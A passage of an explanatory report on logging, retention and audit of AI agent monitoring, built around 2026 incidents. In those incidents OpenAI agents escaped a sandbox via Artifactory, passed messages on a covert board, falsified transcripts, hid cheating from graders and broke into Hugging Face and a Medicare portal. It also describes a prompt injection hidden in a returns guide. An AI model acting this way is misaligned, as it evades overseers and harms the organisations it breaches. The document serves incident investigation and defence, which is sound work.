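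A program that produces log entries should have permission to add them but not to edit or delete them. Only a few people should be able to delete entries, and they should not be the people who run the agents. An agent should not write the official record of its own tool calls. The system that carries out the calls can write it, on a machine where the agent cannot run code. Writing a routine entry every minute also helps, because otherwise a log that someone has cut off looks the same as one from a period with no activity.

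Storing the log separately creates a second copy of any sensitive text it contains, so the shop would have to protect customers' messages in two places.

### Falsified transcripts in the July incident

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face. They found small-scale falsification in about 7% of them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). These cases were obvious, but the reviewers could not rule out subtler ones. They detected no agent that had successfully changed a transcript afterwards. The false parts were therefore apparently false when written, and a hash chain would have preserved them.

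Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave times for individual actions. METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To find out how much activity was missing, METR searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced 100 randomly chosen messages on the agents' message board. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

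The message board was a useful second record, but it was not secure. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, partly because it had seen them try and fail to delete messages, but it had no transcripts from 19 July.

OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding at first, because METR worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied. METR also guessed that a model grading the agents' methods would have used the same kind of transcript.

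Both accounts can be true, but only on assumptions that neither organisation confirms. OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a separate record that the agents could not reach. OpenAI may also have observed different attempts from the ones METR found, since its statement covers only those it saw. Or there may have been nothing to mislead, since METR says that OpenAI's version of the test had no model checking how agents reached their answers, and OpenAI says that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests. OpenAI's statement would then be accurate but not very reassuring, because it would be little evidence of whether a monitor reading these transcripts would have seen the false parts. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing the transcripts that METR flagged with whatever its graders and monitors received from the same runs.

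## How long to keep logs, and the case for keeping less

A hash chain can show that nobody has altered a log, but it cannot recover entries the organisation deleted on schedule. An organisation has to choose its retention period before it knows which incidents it will need to investigate, and it may have good reasons not to keep everything.

### The retention calculation

If a system keeps logs for R days (the retention period) and an incident began D days before the investigation starts (the look-back), the investigator has no records for the first D − R days of the incident when D is greater than R.

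In OpenAI's case, D was 90 days, from 20 April, when agents wrote their first known file to Artifactory, to 19 July, when an alert started the full investigation. OpenAI still had records from April. If it had kept logs for only 30 days, it would have lost the first 60 days of records, up to 19 June.

Much of the explanation lies in those 60 days. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried to reach the internet by attacking Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file on the server. The message board began four days later with another task that lacked a file, and by 17 June agents were also exchanging messages through a second Artifactory server. With 30 days of logs, an investigator would have seen agents obtain an administrator's token on 26 June and break into Hugging Face in July.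 But the message board would already have been in use when the logs began, so the investigator might have blamed the hacking test for behaviour that started in training.

How far back investigators need to look also depends on the question. OpenAI needed records from 8 July, only 11 days before the alert, to find out how agents got from the rebuilt server to the internet. It also re-read the agents' reasoning from past training runs to find out whether training had encouraged the behaviour, and 30-day logs might not have covered any of those runs.

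Ninety days may be too low, because OpenAI describes the April file as the earliest confirmed write to that server in 2026 but does not say how far back the server's records go. If OpenAI had begun its full investigation after the port-sweep alert on 27 June, the look-back D would have been shorter, at 68 days.

### Look-backs in other 2026 incidents

On 19 June, Australian time, another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test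 file.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August while reviewing old training and test runs, and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

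Two other developers had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates Anthropic's disclosure to 30 July and the earliest misconfigured test to April. The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that Google's Gemini broke into several systems by guessing login details, but gives no dates.

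| Incident | First known event | Discovery | Public disclosure | Look-back at discovery | Records known to have survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, investigated by OpenAI | 20 April | 19 July | 21 July | 90 days | Writes to Artifactory; agents' reasoning |
| Medicare portal, investigated by OpenAI | 19 June | 1–12 August | 24 September | 43–54 days | OpenAI's record of the run |
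| Medicare portal, investigated by Services Australia | 19 June | 11 September | 24 September | 84 days | Unknown |
| Anthropic's tests | April | By 30 July | 30 July | At most 120 days | Enough to date the earliest test |
| Google's Gemini | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The two Medicare rows differ because Services Australia depended on OpenAI to tell it about the breach. The agency's 84 days were 54 days until OpenAI documented the breach, another 29 until OpenAI sent the email, and one until somebody read it. If the agency kept its server logs for 60 days, the entries from 19 June still existed when OpenAI documented the breach but were gone by the time the email arrived.

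The breach also took place within about an hour. If investigators have to look back further than the retention period, they will have no logs of an incident that brief, whereas OpenAI would still have had a third of its 90 days of logs under a 30-day rule.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This is good evidence for keeping old transcripts, because OpenAI found the breach by reading records of runs that had ended weeks before. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that its review goes back to November 2025, so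 an organisation could learn of a breach nearly a year after it happened, when few server logs would still cover it.

### What a longer retention period buys

These incidents are too few to show how far back investigations typically go, and they are not a random sample. An organisation that keeps logs for 30 days will rarely discover an intrusion that began 90 days ago, so 30 days will tend to look like enough from its own past incidents.

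How far back an investigation needs to look also depends on how the incident was discovered. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. These reports may come later than automated alerts, which can arrive within minutes, because someone has to notice the damage first.

Suppose look-backs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so longer ones are rarer. The share of incidents with a look-back longer than R is e^(−R/60), and the average number of days lost per incident is 60 × e^(−R/60). The results below assume the shop's agent handles 1,000 chats a day.

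| Retention period | Incidents that lose some history | Average days lost per incident | Chats in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 61% | 36 | 30,000 |
| 90 days | 22% | 13 | 90,000 |
| 180 days | 5% | 3 | 180,000 |
| 365 days | 0.2% | 0.1 | 365,000 |

The mean of 60 days is invented, but part of the pattern holds for any distribution. Keeping logs for one more day recovers that day's records only in incidents with a look-back longer than R, and these become rarer as R grows. Each extra day still adds 1,000 stored chats. Going from 30 days to 90 therefore helps investigators much more than going from 180 to 365, and it adds far fewer chats that someone could steal.

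### The case for keeping less

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and employees paste in contracts and unreleased plans, usually without meaning to create a record. If 20 sessions in a million are harmful, as in the earlier example, 49,999 of every 50,000 stored sessions contain nothing to investigate. Almost everyone whose privacy is put at risk by keeping these logs has done nothing wrong and gets little benefit from them.

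Many companies practise privacy by design, which means collecting and keeping only the personal data that a product needs. Microsoft acknowledges in its guidance on AI incidents that this leaves investigators with less evidence. It calls for "deliberate compromise in both directions" and advises organisations to settle it before an incident. Privacy and security staff will find it harder to agree once an investigator wants a log that has already been deleted under the privacy policy.

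Logs also accumulate secrets. If an agent reads a password, a complete transcript of the run contains it. Transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face help investigators partly by showing which credentials the agents found, but anyone who stole those transcripts while the credentials still worked could have used the credentials.

In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database containing logs of this kind open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats, and Wiz said that whoever found it could take full control of it. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. Nobody has publicly established whether anyone else copied the data first.

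The entries went back only about three weeks, so a 30-day limit would not have deleted any of them. A seven-day limit would have removed roughly two-thirds, while a password would have protected them all. The DeepSeek case is therefore better evidence for controlling access to logs than for deleting them, although a short retention period limits the damage when access control fails.

A court can order a company to keep logs or hand them over, even if they are protected by passwords. In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI argued that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but a second judge upheld it. The duty to preserve new conversations ended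 on 26 September 2025, although OpenAI had to keep those it had already set aside. The court also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and upheld that decision in January 2026.

Users had relied on a deletion date that a court could suspend over a dispute they had no part in. The order did not cover business customers with zero-retention agreements, whose conversations OpenAI had not stored. For someone worried about lawsuits, that is a strong argument for never recording conversations. But the publishers wanted the logs because they believed the deleted conversations might contain copies of their articles. An organisation that an agent has attacked is in a similar position, since its evidence may be in logs that another company deletes on a schedule.

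Cost is a weaker objection, at least for storage. According to Information Age, OpenAI said in the week before the Australian hearing that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with AI models running on about 7,000 dedicated chips. At an assumed price of two US cents per gigabyte a month, storing 50 petabytes costs about $1 million a month, or $33,000 a day. Reviewing the data costs about 15 times as much per day as storing it. Storage is an ongoing cost and the review is temporary, but two months of review at that rate would cost as much as two and a half years of storage.

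The shop's costs are much lower. If each of its 1,000 daily chats takes 100 kilobytes, a year of transcripts comes to about 37 gigabytes, which costs less than a dollar a month to store at the same price. Services that index logs for fast searching charge far more. The shop could use one for recent logs and move older logs to cheap storage, where searches will be slower.

### What providers keep

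A company that rents its model has to know when the provider deletes its prompts and outputs. Under its developer terms in late 2025, OpenAI kept them for up to 30 days to check for abuse, unless the law required longer. Google kept those sent through its Gemini developer service for 55 days. Both periods are shorter than the 84-day look-back in the Medicare case, so a customer who discovered an incident after 84 days could not expect the provider to still have the conversation.

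Some retention periods were much longer. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumers' conversations for up to five years if the consumers let it use the conversations for training. It also kept conversations for up to two years if it had flagged them for breaking its rules, and kept the safety scores its software gave them for up to seven years.

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider generally does not store prompts and outputs after answering a request, but there have been exceptions. OpenAI, which required customers to apply for approval, kept images that its scanner flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Features that depend on stored data, such as uploaded files, were not covered. Anthropic still kept the results of its safety checks and could keep data to comply with the law or combat misuse. Providers often revise these terms, so customers should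 check their own contracts.

A zero-retention contract limits only the provider's copy. The shop could sign one and still keep full transcripts on its own systems, where it decides who can read them and when to delete them. If it keeps none, nobody has a record of what the customer wrote or what the model answered.

Privacy is also a weaker reason to delete some records than others. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic arose during the developers' own training and tests, which involved no customers. A developer can therefore keep transcripts of such runs for a year or more without keeping its customers' chats for as long. It would still need to restrict access, because the transcripts can contain data the agents took. On 12 July, for example, OpenAI's agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a Hugging Face user's account.

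### Ways to store less

Several methods reduce what an organisation stores without giving up logs altogether. Each makes some question harder to answer.

| Method | What the organisation keeps | What an investigator may be unable to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Text without names, addresses or keys | Whose details the agent disclosed |
| Pseudonyms | Sessions under a code for each customer | Whom to warn, if the list of codes is gone |
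| Keeping actions longer than content | Tool calls, row counts and destinations | Why the agent acted |
| Sealed storage with logged access | Everything, behind an approval step | Whether unread records contain an undiscovered incident |
| A hold when an incident opens | Everything that has not yet expired | What happened in the days already deleted |

Redaction removes sensitive details before storage, usually with software that looks for patterns such as phone numbers or keys. It works poorly when an agent disguises data. In July, an agent in one of OpenAI's test runs retrieved Hugging Face credentials by having an outside website turn them into a picture, then reading the picture. Software that searches text for keys would not have found them. Redaction can also remove evidence. If the instruction hidden in the shop's returns guide had contained the attacker's email address, a filter that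 deletes all email addresses would have removed the best lead.

The shop can store a hash of each key instead of the key itself, so that responders can still recognise a leaked key. This is safe for a long random key because nobody can guess it. But hashing does not make a short, predictable detail, such as a phone number, anonymous. There are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer that tests a billion a second would find the right one within ten seconds.

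If the shop replaces customer number 88213 with a pseudonym, such as a random code, an investigator can still see that the same person opened five chats. The shop stores the list that matches codes to customers separately and consults it when it has to warn people. But if someone mentions their street and employer in a chat, the text can still identify them. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on re-identifying people in this kind of data as a reason not to rely on pseudonyms alone. Changing the codes every month would give more protection, but it would hide any pattern that lasts longer than a month.

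Keeping records of actions longer than content is the best general compromise for a business like the shop. It could delete the text of chats after 30 days and keep tool calls, row counts and destinations for a year, unless the law requires it to keep more. If it discovered the returns-guide incident on day 84, it would still know that the agent had read 312 customers' details and written them to a ticket. It could warn the affected customers if the database log identified the rows. But it would have lost the customer's question and the hidden instruction, so it could not tell whether the guide, the customer or a fault had caused the lookup.

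When OpenAI reviewed one training run, it found that the rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, while the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, had risen sharply. If the company had kept only a count of the messages, it would have seen the steady overall rate but missed the rise in serious cases, because identifying those required reading the messages.

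Actions can also be hard to separate from content. The agents' second message board was made entirely of folder names, which a log would normally treat as part of an action. The shop would have to decide whether to keep full web addresses and file paths, which can contain an agent's hidden message or, by accident, a customer's name. Keeping only the name of the site protects privacy but would leave the messages on a board like that one out of the log.

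Sealed storage keeps everything but makes it harder to read. The organisation encrypts old logs, requires two people to approve access, and records each time someone opens them. This protects customers against curious employees and gives an intruder less to steal, as long as the keys are stored elsewhere. It does little against a court order, because the organisation can still open the store. If every search had required a specific suspicion, OpenAI would also have been less likely to discover the Medicare breach, which it found in a review of what it described as billions of runs. Running automated monitoring before sealing the records can reduce this problem, but that monitoring can't use detection methods developed later. OpenAI improved its methods for finding such behaviour after the Hugging Face incident and then applied them to old runs. An organisation should therefore allow occasional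 automated searches of the whole store, with people reading only the runs that the search flags.

A hold suspends deletion once an incident opens. It suits short retention periods because the organisation keeps extra data only when it has a reason to. Without a hold, deletion continues during the investigation, and the oldest day of logs is lost each day. On 5 July, when OpenAI opened its first incident over Artifactory, 30-day logs would have reached back to 5 June. If OpenAI had waited until 19 July to place a hold, it would have lost the first two weeks of those logs. It preserved the compromised server's storage on 5 July, before bringing a rebuilt server online. That was the right order because rebuilding a server can destroy records long before their retention period ends.

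A hold should start broad, because responders do not yet know how far the incident has spread, and narrow as they rule out systems. It also needs an end date, or the organisation will gradually build up the permanent archive that its retention policy was meant to prevent.

Other organisations may need to place holds too. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had delayed its warning to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned to share partial information sooner. A request to preserve logs requires little information. On 12 August, OpenAI could have asked Services Australia to keep the portal's records from 19 June while it continued its own review.

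## Showing auditors that monitoring works

An organisation can keep its logs for a year without noticing what is in them. Customers, regulators and boards therefore ask auditors to check that monitoring works. Auditors usually start work after the period under review, so they have to judge the monitoring from the evidence the organisation can produce.

### Paper, design and operation

To auditors, a "control" is a measure meant to prevent or detect a problem. Suppose the shop has adopted its rule against chats that read more than one customer's record, and an engineer must investigate each alert within 30 minutes. The shop could claim that this control is written down, that its design is sound, or that it operated all year. Each claim needs different evidence.

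| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists on paper | A dated and approved policy | Nobody built the rule |
| The design is sound | The rule's settings, the systems it reads and the people it alerts | The rule works today but was off in March |
| The control operated all year | Dated alerts from the whole year, with who handled each one, when, and what they decided | The rule missed some events, which therefore produced no alert |

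A screenshot of a monitoring rule's settings shows them for only one day, so the auditor should also ask for the history of changes to the rule. Ojewale and colleagues similarly describe model cards, in which developers document a model's uses and limits, as snapshots that cannot replace a continuing record of changes and approvals.

A control can also operate without leaving evidence. Foalem and colleagues examined 85 projects and found 5,733 calls to software libraries for aims such as privacy and fairness, but the developers had not logged the metrics an audit would need. An auditor could confirm from the code that a fairness check exists but could not look up its past results.

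### What an empty alert list can mean

If the shop gives an auditor an empty list of alerts for March, the auditor can't tell from the list whether nothing suspicious happened or the monitor was off.

The likelier explanation depends on how many alerts the monitor normally raises. Suppose that, before seeing the list, the auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that the monitor was off all month. If a working monitor raises an average of λ alerts a month, at random times, the chance of a silent month is e^(−λ). By Bayes' rule, the chance that the monitor was off is then:

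P(off, given no alerts) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × e^(−λ))

| Usual alerts a month | Chance that a working monitor is silent | Chance that the silent monitor was off |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Almost zero | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 5% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 5.5% |

When a monitor that usually raises many alerts goes quiet, an auditor has reason to suspect that it has failed. A tripwire, such as a decoy password, rarely raises an alert even when it works, so a lack of alerts gives the auditor little evidence either way.

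### Heartbeats, coverage inventories and planted events

A heartbeat is a routine signal that a monitor sends to show that it is running. It is more useful if it includes the number of records the monitor has just examined. The shop's agent handles about 1,000 chats a day, so a count of zero for a day means the monitor is running but no longer receiving data.

A coverage inventory lists every system that agents run on and the monitor that reads each system's records. The organization should take the list of systems from an independent source, such as its cloud bill. If the monitoring team writes the list from memory, any system it forgot to monitor will probably be missing from the inventory too.

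OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* illustrates the difference between monitor heartbeats and an inventory of what is monitored. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the hacking tests, but they could have sent uninterrupted heartbeats throughout the attack on Hugging Face. An inventory would have shown that the tests lacked this monitoring.

To show that a monitor can detect a problem, someone has to plant a harmless event that should raise an alert. A heartbeat or an inventory can't show this. The shop could add two fictional customers to its database and have a test chat read both records. The auditor then follows the event from the database entry at 10:00 to the alert at 10:01, the engineer's first look at 10:09 and the suspension of the agent's key at 10:20. The auditor follows it to the end because the alert might go to an engineer who no longer works there.

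The engineers on call should not know about the test in advance. Someone else should know, so that person can step in before a responder shuts down the whole service. The organization also needs to label the event as a test in a separate record, or a later investigator may mistake it for an attack.

Frequent tests give much stronger evidence. If the shop plants one event a month for a year and detects all 12, it can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 22% of such events. If it plants one a day for a year and detects them all, the limit falls to 0.8%. Daily tests would also expose a three-week outage that might fall between two monthly tests. These figures apply only to events like the planted ones.

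OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. It also recommends that organisations have their own AI agents keep trying to break their security guarantees, because staff can accidentally open a gap through several apparently unrelated changes. That is a good reason to test often. Auditors should also choose some of the planted events themselves, because a team that writes both the detector and its tests will tend to test for what the detector already catches. Foalem and colleagues distinguish continuous monitoring, which is management's job, from continuous auditing, which is the job of internal auditors.

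### What a sample of 60 alerts can establish

Suppose the shop's monitors raised 2,400 alerts last year. The auditor checks 60 at random and finds that an engineer investigated each one within 30 minutes and recorded a reason for the decision.

If a fraction p of all the alerts failed this check, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − p)^60. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, the auditor sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

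p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. If the rate were 5% or higher, fewer than one in 20 such samples would contain no failures. Dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same answer.

If an auditor samples 60 of 2,400 alerts and finds no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 5%, so staff could still have mishandled more than 100 alerts. If they had mishandled 48, or 2%, the sample would still be clean about 30% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% requires a clean sample of 299. One failure in the sample of 60 raises the limit to about 7.7%, but the reason for the failure may matter more than the percentage, because a rota with nobody on duty at night is a bigger problem than one forgetful engineer.

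A random sample is also a poor way to find one important alert. If OpenAI's port-sweep alert of 27 June had been one of 2,400, a random sample of 60 would have had only a 2.5% chance of including it. Auditors should examine every alert that staff rated as severe and take a random sample of the rest. They should sample heavily from alerts that staff investigated and dismissed, because staff who wrongly dismiss an alert may also have given it a low severity rating.

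### Events that never entered the log

The auditor can draw a sample only from events that someone recorded. Suppose that 10% of the events that should have raised an alert left no entry at all. The 4.9% limit applies only to the other 90%, so the failure rate across all the events could be as high as:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.049 ≈ 14.4%

A larger sample of alerts barely helps. Even if the auditor checked every alert and found no failures, the overall rate would still be 10%, and the auditor couldn't see that from the alert list.

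To find queries missing from the agent's log, the auditor has to start from a different record, such as the database's own log, and check that its queries also appear in the agent's log. Starting from the agent's log only confirms that the logged queries took place. If the auditor picks 60 queries at random from the database's log, looks for them in the agent's log and finds them all there, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the database's recorded queries are missing from the agent's log.

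Comparing two systems' logs does not reveal an event that neither system recorded. A planted event avoids this problem, because the auditor knows it happened and can look for it in every log that should contain it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's main logging duties cover high-risk AI systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems that form part of the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices. The shop's chat agent would probably not be high-risk. Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that develops it or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, while a deployer is an organisation that uses it in its work.

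| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise |
| 26 | Deployers | Monitor the system; keep the logs under their control for at least six months, with the same exception; report serious incidents to the provider first, then to the authorities |
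| 72 | Providers | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, under a written plan |
| 73 | Providers | Report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

In July 2026, an amending regulation (published on EUR-Lex) postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were late. Articles 72 and 73 were not postponed, so formally they have applied since 2 August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so Articles 72 and 73 will probably have little practical effect until December 2027. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish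 guidance on the monitoring plan that Article 72 requires.

If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new dates, the Act applies to it only after a significant change to its design. The same rule covers later units of that model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

Article 12 covers the purpose of logs in more detail than their contents. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya (*Article 12 Record-Keeping*), logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after release, and let deployers monitor the system's operation. The Article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, reproduces the four fields: the start and end of each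 use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

That list requires the input data for matches but not for searches that found nobody. An auditor sampling from a log that meets only this minimum could check whether the matches were correct, but could not estimate how often the system failed to recognise someone.

The six-month minimum would have covered the 84-day look-back in the Medicare case and OpenAI's 90 days. However, it applies only to logs the company controls, and a provider that builds on a rented model may not control the model server's logs. The amended Article 25 requires such a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider could use that agreement to obtain the logs.

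If one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the amended Act generally puts the EU's AI Office in charge. If such a system is high-risk, its provider reports serious incidents to the office. The office can also order a company to keep the data and documents needed to assess compliance, and fine it for supplying misleading information.

The Act might not have covered the July attack. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended text still excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the model that carried out most of the attack, an internal one that OpenAI had not intended to release.

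### Voluntary standards and American state laws

SOC 2 is an auditing scheme from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. No general law requires companies to have a SOC 2 report, but business customers often ask their suppliers for one. Its criteria require a company to monitor its systems for anomalies, decide whether security events are incidents, and respond to incidents under a defined programme. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six or twelve months, so it is more useful to a customer who cares about monitoring, provided it covers the systems that customer relies on. SOC 2 doesn't specify which fields to log or how long to keep logs.

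ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, is also voluntary, though companies can pay an independent body to certify them. Under its control on event logs, the organisation should decide at which stages of an AI system's life to record events, and should at least record them while the system is in use. The organisation can therefore choose whether to record events during training and testing, the stages at which OpenAI's agents went beyond their limits.

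California and New York regulate developers of the most capable models. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition but gives developers 72 hours to report. An earlier version of the New York act tied reportable incidents to very large harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.

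It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face meets the shared definition of a critical incident. Three of the four types involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and none of these occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count. OpenAI says some models tried to erase or alter their outputs to hide cheating from automated graders. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception probably does not apply. But lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether hiding cheating from a grader shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

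### Would an audit have caught the July 2026 failures?

A common objection is that audits reward paperwork. Policies are easy to write and check, so a company under pressure to pass will improve its documents before its monitoring. OpenAI's incident is a useful test of this objection. Nobody has published an audit of its research environment from before July, so the analysis in the table is based on OpenAI's own account.

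| Failure | Would documents alone have revealed it? | Could a test of operation have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | Possibly, if a reviewer had questioned the design | Yes, if the test went through Artifactory |
| Chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the hacking tests | Only if the documents listed what they covered | Yes, because a planted transcript would have raised no alert |
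| News of the message board did not reach incident leaders in May | Probably not | Perhaps, if the auditor had planted a similar message and followed what staff did |
| Staff let the test continue on 27 June | No | Only if the auditor had judged the decision itself |

OpenAI's case supports the objection. Its documents might have looked reassuring, because they could have accurately described isolated containers, restricted network access and an internal server for software packages.

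On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but the agent then got out through Artifactory. A test of operation that tried only the direct route would have recorded a pass. Testers should try every service that an agent can reach, and check both whether the attempt fails and whether it raises an alert. They might not have found the unknown flaw that agents exploited in July, but agents had been using Artifactory to reach the internet since 26 May.

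Documents could still have exposed one weakness without any test. OpenAI says its network controls were meant to address, among other risks, the difficulty of telling which model was responsible for network activity, yet many workloads shared one Artifactory credential. A reviewer who compared that aim with the design could have seen the conflict, so the objection is overstated if it means that documents are worthless.

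The 27 June alert is the hardest case for auditors. Responders investigated it before letting the test continue, so an auditor who checked only whether someone had responded would have found no fault. To call the decision to continue a failure, the auditor would have needed a rule that it broke, such as the escalation requirements OpenAI is now drawing up, and the lack of a written rule was part of the problem.

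Companies can also game tests of operation. If auditors measure how many alerts staff close within 30 minutes, staff can close them without much thought, or managers can raise the alert threshold so that fewer appear. Unannounced planted events are harder to game because staff do not know which alerts are tests. However, auditors need access to live systems to plant them, and a company may reasonably want to limit that access because it can put customers' data at risk.

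The period an audit covers matters as much as its method. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July. That scope was sensible for studying how the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it left out the discovery in May and the alert in June. IANS Research reports that security practitioners still see open questions about which controls and governance the industry should adopt. One useful requirement would be to let auditors choose the period they examine. They could then have included 26 May to 5 July, when staff twice saw agents using the message board and the tests continued.

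## Learning from an incident afterwards

An audit checks whether controls worked during a past period, but after an incident an organisation also has to improve them. It has learned from the incident only if it makes a change that reduces the chance of a similar one or lets staff detect it sooner, and a reminder in the incident report to be careful does not do either.

To learn from an incident, investigators reconstruct the sequence of events, separate causes from coincidences, change a control, and then test the change against the recorded events.

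The shop's log shows the order of events in the returns-guide incident. Suppose the shop had also changed its system prompt the day before the leak, so there are two possible causes. Engineers can rerun the recorded chat with the old prompt and the altered guide, using a copy of the database. If the agent still fetches everyone's details in about three runs out of ten, as it did with the new prompt, the prompt change probably didn't cause the leak.

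The shop then limits the agent's key to the current customer's record. To test this, an engineer submits the recorded query from 10:02:14 with the new key, and the database should refuse it. One attempt is nearly enough because a database applies the same permissions every time. If the shop had only told the model to ignore instructions in documents, it would need at least nine clean runs in a row, because at a 30% failure rate eight would still happen by chance about 6% of the time. A sparse log would not support either test, since the first needs the text of the query and the second needs the exact prompt and the retrieved passage.

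### Hugging Face's reconstruction

On 27 July 2026, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline of the July attack. According to the summary Schneier quotes, the company recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. It worked mainly from logs retrieved from the agents' outside launchpad, translating the entries into commands and then matching them with its own records from the machines that process datasets and from its public interface.

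noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a second-hand summary, gives the number of actions for each day.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a way to send commands |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters |
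| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

About two-thirds of the actions took place on the weekend. Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but according to noze, nothing combined them or raised the alerts' severity enough. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This addresses the recorded failure well, but it will help only if the system rates the next attack as serious.

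Much of the evidence was unreadable at first because the agents had cut the stolen data into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with a key. A plain search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after reproducing the key. If Hugging Face had relied on the plain search, it might have replaced only a quarter of the stolen credentials and believed it had finished.

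Investigators also had to work out which actions mattered. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told her that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud service included a setting that made the service only simulate it. A log that recorded the commands' names but not their settings would therefore have made these simulated commands look real.

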